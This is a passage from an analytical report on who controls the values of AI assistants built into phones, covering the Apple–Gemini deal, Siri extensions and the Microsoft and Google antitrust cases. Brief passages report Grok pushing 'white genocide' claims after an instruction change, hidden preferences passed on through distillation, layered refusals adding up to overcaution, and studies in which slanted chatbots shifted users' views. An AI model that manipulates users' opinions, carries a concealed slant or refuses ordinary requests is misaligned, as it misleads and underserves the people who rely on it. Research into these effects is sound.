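In the same example, a right of access can leave people worse off overall. Suppose automated shopping also puts costs of 8 on other people, through fraud or overloaded systems. The maker still gains 0.5 by going ahead, but everyone together loses 0.5. Zhang and Xu therefore reject an unconditional right and propose certified delegation, under which a service must admit an agent that passes checks on matters such as the user's authorisation, record-keeping, security and request rate, and may refuse any other. In their simulations, this wastes less than either a veto or an unlimited right. They chose the simulation values themselves and do not offer them as estimates for Amazon or WeChat.

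The checks do not answer shops' objection that agents could cost them advertising income. Many shops earn money by showing advertisements to people as they browse, and an agent that goes straight to the product ignores them. Zhang and Xu list this among the effects a service may reasonably worry about. Yet if lost advertising justified a refusal, almost any shop could refuse almost any agent, and the right would mean very little. A shop could instead charge agents a fee or raise its prices, which would at least let customers decide whether the agent is worth it.

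The right would address refusals by apps and websites but leave the platform owner's control mostly intact, because it does not oblige anyone to provide a new technical connection. A customer could send ChatGPT to Amazon's website even if Amazon objected, but ChatGPT would still need Google's approval to press buttons in the Amazon app on an Android phone.

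## Who sets the values of a built-in assistant

An assistant with permission to open the taxi app still has to choose a taxi firm. The user may also ask it whether the clinic's treatment is safe. The company that controls the default setting decides which assistant gets these requests. Its control over the answers depends on who trained the model, who adjusted it afterwards, and how much the law and the user can change.

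### From training to settings

A model gets its first values from its maker. The maker trains it on a large body of text and then trains it further by rewarding some answers over others. This training gives the model settled habits, such as how readily it discusses a medical treatment and how soon it tells people to see a doctor.

Some makers publish the rules behind this further training. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from the developer whose product uses the model, then the user's. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly ranks Anthropic first, then "operators" (businesses that build on Claude), then users. Operators can narrow what Claude does or, within limits, widen it, but they may not turn Claude against its users. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that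 they can look elsewhere. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app are shorter and mostly cover harmful content that the app should avoid.

A platform owner can change the model's behaviour in several ways. It can train the model further (fine-tuning). It can add written instructions that the model receives with every request and that users normally don't see. It can also run filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them.

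Governments can forbid certain answers or make it unattractive to offer an assistant at all. Users have the least influence. They can ask for short answers or the cheapest taxi, or switch to another assistant, but they generally can't override a refusal.

**Who controls the answer to a question about the clinic's treatment**

| Layer | Who controls it | What it can change | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
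| Training | Model maker | Whether the model discusses the treatment freely, cautiously or not at all | A platform owner that has its own copy of the model and may retrain it |
| Fine-tuning, instructions and filters | Platform owner | Whether the user sees the answer that the model would have given | Governments; also the model maker, if it only rents out access |
| Law | Governments | Whether a company may give that answer, or offer the assistant, in a country | Nobody, though a company can go to court or leave the market |
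| Settings | User | The style of the answer, and which assistant gives it | All of the above |

Who sets a built-in assistant's values depends largely on whether the company offering it rents the model or has its own copy. A company that rents sends each request to the model maker's servers. It can add instructions and filters, but the maker's fixed rules still apply, and the maker can end its access. A company with its own copy can retrain the model to remove behavior the maker trained into it. The maker can then enforce its rules only through its contract with the company.

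Adding a refusal is also easier than removing one. Suppose that out of 100 health questions, the model refuses 4 and the platform owner's filter blocks 6, including 2 that the model would have refused anyway. The user gets no answer to 8 questions. The filter cannot improve the model's answers to the other 92, or make it answer the 4 it refuses. An assistant controlled by several companies therefore tends to become more cautious than any one of them intended. Recommendations don't accumulate in this way, because the assistant has to choose one taxi to book, and the company that adjusts the ranking last has the most influence over that choice.

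Microsoft's Copilot shows fairly clearly how a platform owner can override a model. In June 2024, *Wired* reported in *Google's and Microsoft's AI Chatbots Refuse to Say Who Won the 2020 US Election* that Copilot declined to answer and suggested a web search. ChatGPT answered that Joe Biden had won. Both products used OpenAI's GPT-4 models, so the difference almost certainly came from Microsoft's own rules. Google's Gemini also declined, so two platform owners made the same choice regardless of who trained the model.

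Editing an assistant's instructions can be enough to change its values within hours. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions. Few users of a built-in assistant could detect a subtler change, such as a preference for one taxi firm.

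### Laws that change the answer

China has the most direct rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and make the provider responsible for what its model produces. Apple is now testing Apple Intelligence in China. Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China. If that plan holds, the default assistant on an iPhone in Shanghai will follow different rules and use a different company's model than the same assistant on an identical iPhone in Chicago.

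The United States has so far used its buying power to influence how language models behave. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't apply to an assistant on a private phone, but a company that trains one model for all its customers has a reason to make it meet those standards.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act affects an assistant's values only indirectly, because it contains no rule about what an assistant may recommend or refuse. Citing the Act, Apple chose to withhold Siri AI from iPhones in the EU, so people there who want a capable assistant on an iPhone have to use another company's, with that company's values.

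### What Apple and Google have disclosed

Apple's agreement with Google is the most important case because it could put one company's model behind the default assistants on both iPhones and Android phones. In a two-paragraph joint statement, the companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They said Apple had judged Google's technology the "most capable foundation", and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests on servers without keeping the data.

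The statement gives no price and no information about refusals or who may retrain the models. Apple declined to comment on the terms, and Google referred the American broadcaster CNBC back to the statement, according to a passage quoted by Daring Fireball (2026), a blog about Apple.

Most of the widely repeated details of the agreement come from unnamed sources. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a summary from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, credits Bloomberg with the figure of $1 billion a year and the *Financial Times* with the report that the deal was a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. Other reported details include a Gemini model that Google had modified to run on Apple's servers, with 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training).

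The relevant reports come from the technology news site The Information. 9to5Mac (2026) quoted its January account, in which a person involved in the project said that Apple could ask Google to change aspects of how Gemini worked, and could otherwise fine-tune the model itself to answer as Apple preferred. In the prototype, answers carried no Google branding. In a later column, The Information reported that Apple had "complete access" to the Gemini model in its own data centres and could use it to make smaller models. If so, Apple has its own copy of the model, which would put it in a far stronger position than a company that sends requests to Google.

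Apple's public account in June mostly matched this picture. It described five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google", which Apple trained further on examples of good answers and through several rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores. In-house graders assess the answers for truthfulness, presentation and how well they follow the request. For sensitive subjects, Apple has its own list of content categories, does further training in many languages and runs separate filter models. The account did not include the list, so readers cannot check whether it covers the clinic's treatment.

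Apple's executives were keen to separate Siri AI from Gemini. Welch (2026) reported in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers." Federighi also said that "none" of Google's assistant is in Apple's system, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Both remarks are compatible with the joint statement, because a model can be based on Gemini without being one of the versions that Google offers to its customers.

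### How much of Gemini's character might carry over

Accounts differ on how Google's technology got into Apple's models. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* describes the cloud models as Apple's own, trained on proprietary data and then refined with data from Google's most advanced models. DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes the whole family as distilled from unspecified Gemini models. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's answers, and it could pick up the larger model's preferences as well as its skills.

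A 2025 experiment suggests that this could happen unnoticed. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke a strict format and trained a second model on the rest. Training on these numbers raised the rate at which the second model named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model, or a very similar one.

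Whether this applies to Siri AI therefore depends on what Apple's models were built from. In its June account, Apple refers to "a common initial foundation" for all five models but does not identify its origin. If the foundation was Gemini, some of Gemini's habits could survive where Apple didn't think to check. If Apple started from its own model, this hidden transfer is less likely, though ordinary imitation of Google's answers could still pass habits on. In either case, Apple's later training can change any habit it notices and dislikes.

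### Who decides what Siri refuses

No public source states outright who decides what Siri AI refuses, but the evidence points to Apple. Apple has its own categories of sensitive content and its own filters, controls the final step before an answer reaches the user and, according to press accounts, has the right to retrain the model. Its contract with Google could, however, include unpublished conditions. For example, Google might have forbidden certain uses of its technology, as AI companies often do, and Apple would then have to refuse those requests regardless of its own preferences. The investigation of the agreement that Scott Morton has called for could reveal such terms.

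Google also hosts Apple's most powerful model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, on Nvidia chips in its data centres. The model handles tasks such as using tools over several steps, probably including any as complex as ordering a taxi. Apple executive Sebastien Marineau-Mes, quoted by Welch, told reporters that Apple devices are allowed to communicate only with software that Apple has signed. If that covers the model as well as the programs around it, Google cannot secretly replace the model with one that has different values. Google could still refuse to renew the agreement, and Apple would then need another source for its next generation of models.

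For now, Apple appears to control Siri's values and to depend on Google for its abilities. Google could gain influence over those values by offering Apple a better model only on conditions about how Apple used it, but there is no sign that Google has done so.

### Extensions in iOS 27

Apple can also let another company's values into the iPhone through an extension that connects Siri to that company's chatbot. Before the release, MacRumors reported that the choice of outside models would cover Siri itself as well as writing and image tools, and that any company could take part by adding support.

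Apple released something much smaller. Tom's Guide noted in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* that Apple announced no extension to other chatbots at its June conference. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 describes an Extensions setting but names only ChatGPT in its instructions. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026), Claude can appear as an extension in the same way only through Model Delegation, the dormant option that pdfu found.

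Siri AI sends a request to ChatGPT only if the user asks for ChatGPT. Someone who asks "is this treatment safe?" gets Apple's answer, and would have to say "ask ChatGPT whether this treatment is safe" to get OpenAI's. According to Apple's guide, this applies to any prompt, photo or file, and no setting sends them to OpenAI automatically.

The older Siri analysed each request and offered to pass it to ChatGPT if ChatGPT might have useful results, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* (December 2025). Users could also let Siri send such requests without asking. Apple's software therefore decided which questions reached ChatGPT. This gave Apple subtle control, but it also brought OpenAI's answers to people who would never have thought to ask for them. Under the new arrangement, the user decides, and Apple's model answers any request the user doesn't think to send elsewhere.

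In the separate Siri app, a user can hold down the text box and pick ChatGPT. Mendes found in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that closing and reopening the June test version switched the user back to Siri, even in the middle of a conversation with ChatGPT. Mendes could not tell whether this was a fault or intended. Users could not make ChatGPT the permanent choice. Neither assistant could see what the user had said to the other, so a person who had just explained a medical history to Siri would have to explain it again to ChatGPT.

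The terms for ChatGPT's answers inside Siri also depend on whether the user signs in. Without an account, OpenAI must not train on the request or, unless the law requires it, keep it. With an account, the user's ChatGPT settings apply, and OpenAI may keep the request and train on it. Parents can block the extension through Screen Time, the iPhone's system of usage limits, which may leave a child with only Apple's answers.

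*Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) also reports that developers began testing app connections in November. With these connections, Apple's model still selects which of the connected taxi firms to suggest when the user hasn't named one.

So on an iPhone, Apple's control of the default assistant comes close to setting the values for any request the user doesn't deliberately send elsewhere. Users can always open the ChatGPT app instead, but Apple doesn't let them choose whose judgement Siri uses by default.

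### How far the leading models differ

Who sets a built-in assistant's values would matter little if all the leading models gave the same answers, and they often do. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots, and compared answers from more than 70 models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers described time as a river or a weaver. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers was mostly between 71% and 82%. A user who switches assistants may therefore get much the same advice in a different tone.

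But similar wording can hide different priorities, which become visible when two good aims conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between values, such as being useful to a business and being fair to its customers. The models diverged strongly in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and models from OpenAI and xAI efficiency. The researchers built the requests to provoke disagreement, so everyday questions would produce less of it.

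Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. All five broke the rules together 5 to 13 times as often on requests where the models disagreed with each other as on other requests. In these cases, some rules contradicted each other and others were too vague to determine what a model should do. A platform owner that promised to follow OpenAI's rules would still have many decisions to make.

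People notice political differences too. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly every model as leaning left, and Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed. They saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which they saw as closest to neutral. The study measured how answers look to readers, not whether they are accurate. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant. The platform owner can give the model instructions too, so it can reduce a slant inherited from the model maker, or add one.

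Shopping tests are more informative than political ones about how an assistant would choose a taxi. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation online shop and had agents based on several leading models choose products, while randomly varying each product's position, price, rating and labels. Position affected every model's choices, but the models favoured different positions. They tended to choose products less often when these were labelled "sponsored" and more often when the shop had endorsed them. The best-selling products differed between models, and sometimes changed when a maker updated its model. A taxi firm could therefore lose much of its trade overnight after a model update, even if nobody had intended that effect.

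### Whether a slant changes what users think

The early evidence came from writing aids. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a version of GPT-3 set to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue that side in the post, and their own opinions, surveyed afterwards, also moved towards it. GPT-3 is now a very old model, so the study matters mainly as the start of this line of research.

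*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested the idea on a larger scale, in two experiments with 2,582 people on topics including standardised tests and the death penalty. Biased autocomplete suggestions again shifted users' attitudes in the direction of the bias. Most participants did not notice the bias, and telling them about it beforehand or afterwards did not remove the effect. This is especially relevant to operating systems because Apple, Google and Microsoft all put writing aids where people type every day, and some of Microsoft's cannot be uninstalled.

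Conversation has similar effects. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Participants gave their views on obscure political topics and divided a city's budget between services, before and after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Those who talked to a slanted chatbot moved towards its position, including many from the opposing party. People who knew more about AI moved somewhat less. Conversations typically lasted only about five exchanges.

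Opinions on familiar political questions are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that openly argued for one of the candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were closer to 10 points. The American figure is small, but larger than the estimates for television advertising that the researchers used for comparison.

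A platform owner can train a model further and change its instructions even if another company built the original, and both can make the model more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment in which almost 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the argument to the individual, and often a larger effect than using a bigger model. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

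These experiments are all limited by their design, because the researchers chose a strong slant and measured its effect soon afterwards. A commercial assistant has reasons to avoid an obvious slant, and most requests have no political content. On the other hand, the participants used the assistant for minutes, while a phone's owner may use one for years. Nobody has published a comparable trial of Siri AI or of Gemini as it comes on a phone, so the experiments show that a default assistant could shift its users' views, but they don't show that any assistant has done so.

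### Counting rule-setters and counting models

The HHI, the sum of squared shares, can show how much these distinctions matter. Suppose 60% of people have an Android phone and 40% an iPhone, and each kind comes with its own default assistant. On both kinds, 30% of users switch from the default to one of three rivals, in equal numbers. The Android assistant then has 42% of all users (70% of 60%), the iPhone's has 28%, and each rival has 10%.

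If each of the five companies sets its own assistant's rules, the index is:

0.42² + 0.28² + 3 × 0.10² ≈ 0.28

Now suppose that both default assistants rest on one maker's model and that this maker's values prevail in both. Their shares combine into 70%:

0.70² + 3 × 0.10² = 0.52

The shared model nearly doubles the index, although no user has changed phone or assistant. If 60% of users leave the default instead of 30%, the index falls to about 0.20 with separate models and 0.28 with a shared one. With a shared model, therefore, twice as many people have to leave to bring concentration down to its level when models are separate and 30% leave. The best available evidence on how many people leave in practice comes from choice screens in browsers and search.

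The calculation also assumes that users who leave the default spread out evenly among its rivals, but so far most people who want a different assistant have chosen ChatGPT. If every user who leaves goes to the same rival, the results change considerably.

**Concentration of control over values in a hypothetical phone market (HHI)**

| Share of users who leave the default | Where they go | Each assistant's owner sets its rules | One model maker's values prevail in both defaults |
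|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Three equal rivals | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 60% | Three equal rivals | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 30% | One rival | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 60% | One rival | 0.44 | 0.52 |

When each operating system's owner sets its own rules and there is only one popular alternative, control becomes more concentrated as more users leave the default assistants, because the rival ends up with more users than either default. Weakening the defaults disperses control over values only if people have several good alternatives.

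The index counts one assistant per person, although many people use two. It gives the same weight to a user who asks for the weather as to one who asks how to vote. It treats five companies as five independent sources of values, although their models give similar answers to many questions. It also leaves out national law, which can impose one rule on all five companies or make one company's assistant behave differently in different countries.

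Its largest simplification is to assume that assistants that share a model also share values. Two assistants can start from the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and refuse different questions, as Copilot and ChatGPT did in 2024. Given current evidence about Apple's training and filters, 0.28 is a better description than 0.52 of who decides what Siri and Gemini refuse. The higher figure may be more accurate for habits that nobody at Apple has thought to check, such as which of two equally good taxi firms the model tends to mention first.

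## What the browser and search cases found about bundling

Competition authorities have challenged bundled software before. In two large cases, Microsoft had used Windows to promote its own browser, media player and server software. In two others, Google had secured the best positions on phones for its search engine. The authorities won the main part of all four. The cases span thirty years, which is long enough to see what happened to each market after the rulings.

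### Internet Explorer and Windows

In the mid-1990s most people browsed the web with Navigator, a browser from the start-up Netscape. Navigator ran on several operating systems, and developers could write programs for it instead of for Windows. If enough developers did, people would care less which operating system their computer used. Microsoft therefore had a reason to compete for browser users even though it gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer.

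Microsoft competed with Netscape's Navigator partly through contracts, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explained in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). PC makers that licensed Windows could not remove Internet Explorer's icon, change what appeared when a customer first switched on the computer, or rearrange the desktop to promote other products. They could add Navigator, but many didn't, because beginners who saw two browser icons would make expensive calls to the maker's support line. Microsoft also had exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest internet providers in North America. AOL, the most important, agreed to supply other browsers only to customers who asked, and to no more than 15% of its subscribers.

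Microsoft also favored Explorer in the code of Windows 98. It took Explorer off the list of programs that users could uninstall. It put browser code and system code in the same files, so that deleting those files would cripple Windows. In some situations, Windows opened Explorer even if the user had chosen another default browser.

The trial judge found against Microsoft and in June 2000 ordered it to split in two. A year later, all seven appeal judges agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but they cancelled the split and rejected much of the rest of the ruling. For each practice, they asked whether it harmed competition, whether Microsoft had a legitimate reason for it, and whether the government had rebutted that reason.

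**What the appeal court decided about Microsoft's conduct, 2001**

| Conduct | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping PC makers from removing icons or changing the start-up sequence | Illegal | It kept them from promoting rival browsers |
| Stopping PC makers from automatically replacing the Windows desktop with another interface | Legal | Replacing the desktop would drastically alter Microsoft's copyrighted work |
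| Leaving Explorer off the uninstall list and mixing its code with the system's | Illegal | Microsoft gave no specific justification |
| Opening Explorer despite the user's choice of default | No liability | Microsoft gave technical reasons, and the government did not rebut them |
| Giving Explorer away | Legal | Competition law rarely condemns a low price |
| Exclusive deals with internet providers | Illegal | They closed one of the two best ways to distribute a browser |
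| Trying to monopolise the browser market | Verdict reversed | The government had not defined that market or shown that entering it was hard |
| Tying Explorer to Windows | Sent back to the trial court | The trial judge had applied too simple a test |

The tying claim is closest to the everyday idea of bundling. The trial judge had applied an automatic rule that makes a tie illegal if it joins two separate products, the seller has market power in one of them, buyers cannot refuse the other, and the tie affects a substantial amount of trade. The appeal judges feared that this rule would punish any company that was first to combine two products usefully. They noted that nearly every seller of operating systems, including those with no market power, included a browser, which suggested that customers benefited. They held that a court would have to weigh the benefits of this tie against its harm.

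In September 2001, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Informs Microsoft of Plans for Further Proceedings* (2001) that it would drop its claim that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows, and would no longer seek a break-up, to get a remedy sooner. The American courts therefore condemned the ways Microsoft kept other browsers off new computers, but never finally decided whether it could include its own browser with Windows.

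The settlement that a new judge approved in November 2002 took the same approach. Microsoft could keep the browser's code in Windows, but PC makers could promote rival browsers and hide Internet Explorer, and Microsoft could not retaliate against them. Microsoft also had to disclose the parts of Windows that its own browser and similar programs relied on, and a committee of technical experts monitored compliance.

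### Why Explorer declined

Ennis (2021), in *U.S. v. Microsoft*, combined several sources to track Internet Explorer's share of American browser use. The share was under 20% in August 1996, when Netscape complained to the government, and about 45% in June 1998, when an appeals court overturned a temporary order against the bundling. It was over 90% when the case ended and had fallen below 50% by 2012.

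Ennis tested whether the trend changed at any of five moments in the case. To do this, Ennis first converted the share s into y = ln(s/(1−s)), which is about −1.4 when the share is 20%, 0 at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. The model is:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·(t − t\*)·D(t) + u(t)

Here t\* is the date under test, D(t) is 0 before that date and 1 from then on, and u(t) is random error. The slope of the line is β₁ before t\* and β₁ + β₂ afterwards. The date the court finished reviewing the settlement fitted the data better than the dates of the two complaints, the break-up order or its reversal. When Ennis ran the model over every possible date, it selected the last quarter of 2002, when the case closed.

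This is weaker evidence for the settlement's effect than it appears, because a model with one bend tends to put it near the peak of any share that rises and then falls, whatever caused the fall. Explorer also had little room left to grow by then. Ennis had no comparison group, such as a country where no settlement applied, and did not intend the tests to identify causes.

There are at least two other explanations. One is broadband, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. In the 1990s browsers mostly came on disks or with new computers, so Microsoft's control of those channels mattered a great deal. With a fast connection, anyone could download Firefox in a few minutes. Another is that Microsoft neglected its product, releasing no major new version of Explorer between 2001 and 2006. The same default had helped to take Explorer past 90%, so the Competitive Enterprise Institute's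 *Microsoft to Retire Internet Explorer* goes too far in concluding that defaults are not enough to make people use something. But the trial judge, in findings published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006), also attributed part of the rise to Explorer's better quality and to its being free.

The government gave the settlement more credit. In *Justice Department Tells Court that Microsoft Settlement Promotes Competition and Consumer Choice* (2007), the U.S. Department of Justice cited growing competition from Firefox, Opera and Safari. When the settlement expired in 2011, the department added in *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* that the settlement had helped create the conditions for cloud services and mobile devices. The department was evaluating its own settlement, but Google did persuade Sony in 2009 to ship PCs with Chrome, a kind of deal that Microsoft's old contracts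 had made unattractive.

Explorer's share is also an odd measure of success, because the case was about how Microsoft protected its Windows monopoly. The Baltimore Sun opinion piece *As Antitrust Case Ends, Microsoft Is Victorious In Defeat* (2011) argued that the remedy had failed because Microsoft's monopoly in PC operating systems was as strong as in 1998. The Justice Department had already answered this criticism in 2007, when it said the settlement did not aim to shrink the monopoly because the department had never proved that Microsoft gained it illegally.

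The settlement probably helped keep the market open to Firefox and Chrome, but fast downloads and better products seem to explain more of Explorer's decline. Those products could win because a browser downloaded onto Windows could do nearly everything Explorer could. On the iPhone, by contrast, Apple for many years required every browser to use Apple's software for displaying web pages. People could install Chrome, but Google could not make it display pages any faster or better than Safari.

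### Windows without Media Player

In Europe, Microsoft's rivals complained about other products. In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for tying Windows Media Player to Windows. Customers who wanted a competing player, from RealNetworks or another company, had to find and download it themselves.

*Ex Post Assessment of European Competition Policy* (Gore and van Rooijen, 2021), a draft conference report by an economist and a lawyer, describes a feedback loop created by bundling Microsoft's media player with Windows. Companies that published music and video favoured Microsoft's format because they knew every Windows PC had the player. This gave people more reason to use the player, which made the format even more attractive to publishers.

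The Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without Media Player. The order allowed Microsoft to keep selling the full version and to charge the same price for both, which it did. In 2006 Microsoft reported selling 1,787 copies of the reduced version, Windows XP N, compared with 35.5 million of the full version. The big PC makers had said they had no plans to install Windows XP N.

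Customers had little reason to choose XP N when it cost the same as the full version. Suppose both versions cost 100 and a customer would pay 2 for Media Player. The full version then leaves that customer 2 better off. Someone who prefers another player can install it on either version, so they gain nothing from XP N either, except perhaps disk space. If XP N had cost 95, it would have attracted everyone who valued Media Player at less than 5.

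Gore and van Rooijen trace the mistake to the legal theory. A tying case is about whether customers can get one product without the other. Windows XP N gave them that choice, but the economic problem was that they had no reason to take it. The Commission had not objected to Microsoft's prices or to the player's prominent position, so it did not regulate either. In earlier settlement talks, Microsoft had offered to include three rival players in Windows and let customers pick a default, which might have done more for competition. The Commission later took a similar approach to Internet Explorer in Europe, with a screen that offered users other browsers.

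Media Player did not take over the market, even though the remedy had hardly any effect. By 2007 the Justice Department was citing the popularity of Apple's iTunes and Adobe's Flash. Each offered something Microsoft's player did not. iTunes worked with the iPod, and Flash played video inside a web page.

### Access to Windows for rival servers

The other half of the 2004 decision resembles the dispute over assistants more closely. Offices use servers to store files, run printers and check passwords, and the servers have to communicate with the office's PCs. Microsoft sold server software as well as Windows, and it refused to give competitors full details of how Windows PCs communicated with servers. Competitors tried to work out the details themselves, at great cost and with limited success. The Commission found that they could not compete without the information and ordered Microsoft to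 supply it on reasonable terms.

It did not say what terms were reasonable, and the two sides argued about this for years. In 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft a further €899 million for charging too much. Few competitors had taken a licence by then. According to figures from Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, Microsoft's share of this server market rose from 35–40% in 1999 to about 60% in 2004 and 70–75% by 2007.

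The technical information came into wider use once it was cheap. In December 2007, a foundation paid €10,000 for the documents on behalf of Samba, a free program that lets other systems work with Windows networks. Two months later, Microsoft began publishing much of its technical information for free. By 2012, Microsoft knew of about 90 commercial products that used the information, and Samba had released its first full alternative to Microsoft's system for managing users and passwords.

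The remedy thus worked technically eight years after the decision, but market leadership changed little. Gore and van Rooijen warn against calling this a failure, because Microsoft may have kept its lead by having a better product once access was fair. But by then many offices had also built their networks around Microsoft's servers. A rival assistant that got equal access to Android in 2034 could likewise find its potential users already committed to another assistant.

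### Google's terms for Android

Google gives the basic Android software away, but phone makers need a licence for the Play store and Google's other apps. According to PPC Land's *Google loses 4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal*, the Commission began investigating these terms in April 2015. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes the three sets of agreements that the Commission condemned in July 2018:

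- Distribution agreements required a phone maker that wanted the Play store to install Google Search and the Chrome browser too.
- Anti-fragmentation agreements withheld the Play store and Google Search from a maker that sold any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- Revenue-share agreements paid phone makers and mobile networks part of Google's advertising income if they installed no rival search engine on an agreed range of devices.

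The anti-fragmentation agreements covered all of a manufacturer's devices, so a company that sold twenty models with the Play Store risked losing the store on all of them if it launched one with an unapproved version of Android. The Commission found that the agreements had prevented several large manufacturers from making devices with Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android.

The Commission fined Google €4.343 billion. In September 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and on 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal, which ended the case.

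The Court of Justice accepted that people tend to keep a preinstalled app, which it called a status quo bias. It also agreed that Google had not shown that users' preferences or the quality of its search engine were enough to explain this behaviour. The Commission did not have to reconstruct what the market would have looked like without the agreements, or show that the agreements could shut out a competitor as efficient as Google. This makes it easier to bring a case while rivals are still small.

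By the end of 2018, Google had begun letting phone makers in Europe license the Play store without Search or Chrome, for a fee reportedly as high as $40 a device. Google reportedly offered to cover some or all of that fee if they installed Search and Chrome anyway. As with XP N, the unbundled version was available, but there was little reason to choose it. Google later added a screen on which new users picked a search engine, but its share of mobile searches in Europe stayed above 90% in the years that followed.

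### Google's payments for search

The US government sued Google in October 2020. The case centred on Google's payments to be the default search engine. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021, most of it to Apple, which received 36% of the revenue from searches in its Safari browser. On Android, Google's licences required manufacturers to put the Google search box on the home screen.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. Google's default-search contracts covered about half of all searches in the United States. They deprived rivals of both customers and the search data that help improve results. Google received about nine times as many searches a day as all its competitors combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices.

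The trial produced unusually direct evidence of how much defaults affect which search engine people use. In 2020 Google estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's devices if another search engine became the default there. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only about 6% of searches overall. The Bing figure exaggerates the effect, because people who dislike Microsoft's products are unlikely to use Edge. Google's estimate is more persuasive, because the company had billions of dollars at stake and no reason to overstate its losses.

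By the time Judge Mehta considered remedies in 2025, generative AI had become a central subject of the case. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome and stop paying to be the default search engine. He refused both requests in September. He thought a ban on payments would badly hurt companies that relied on the money, such as the browser maker Mozilla, and that AI companies were already better placed to challenge Google than most search engines had been for decades.

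Mehta did extend the remedies to AI. Nobody had proved that Google had a monopoly in AI assistants, but the judge wanted to prevent it from using the same methods to get one. The order puts the Gemini app under the same rules as Search, Chrome and the older Google Assistant. Google may pay Samsung to install Gemini or make it the default, but it may not:

- forbid Samsung to offer a rival assistant as well;
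- require Samsung to install Gemini in order to get the Play store;
- make payments for one of these products depend on placing another;
- sign up Samsung for more than a year at a time.

The one-year limit, which Mehta settled in the final terms that December, lets competitors bid every year. The order protects phones like the Galaxy S26, which has three assistants. But the S26 may not be a result of the order, because the press reported Samsung's talks with Perplexity before Mehta's decision.

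Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and let them use its search results for a limited time. This could matter to assistants, which need a search engine to answer questions about anything recent. An OpenAI executive testified that in 2024 Google turned down the company's request to use its results.

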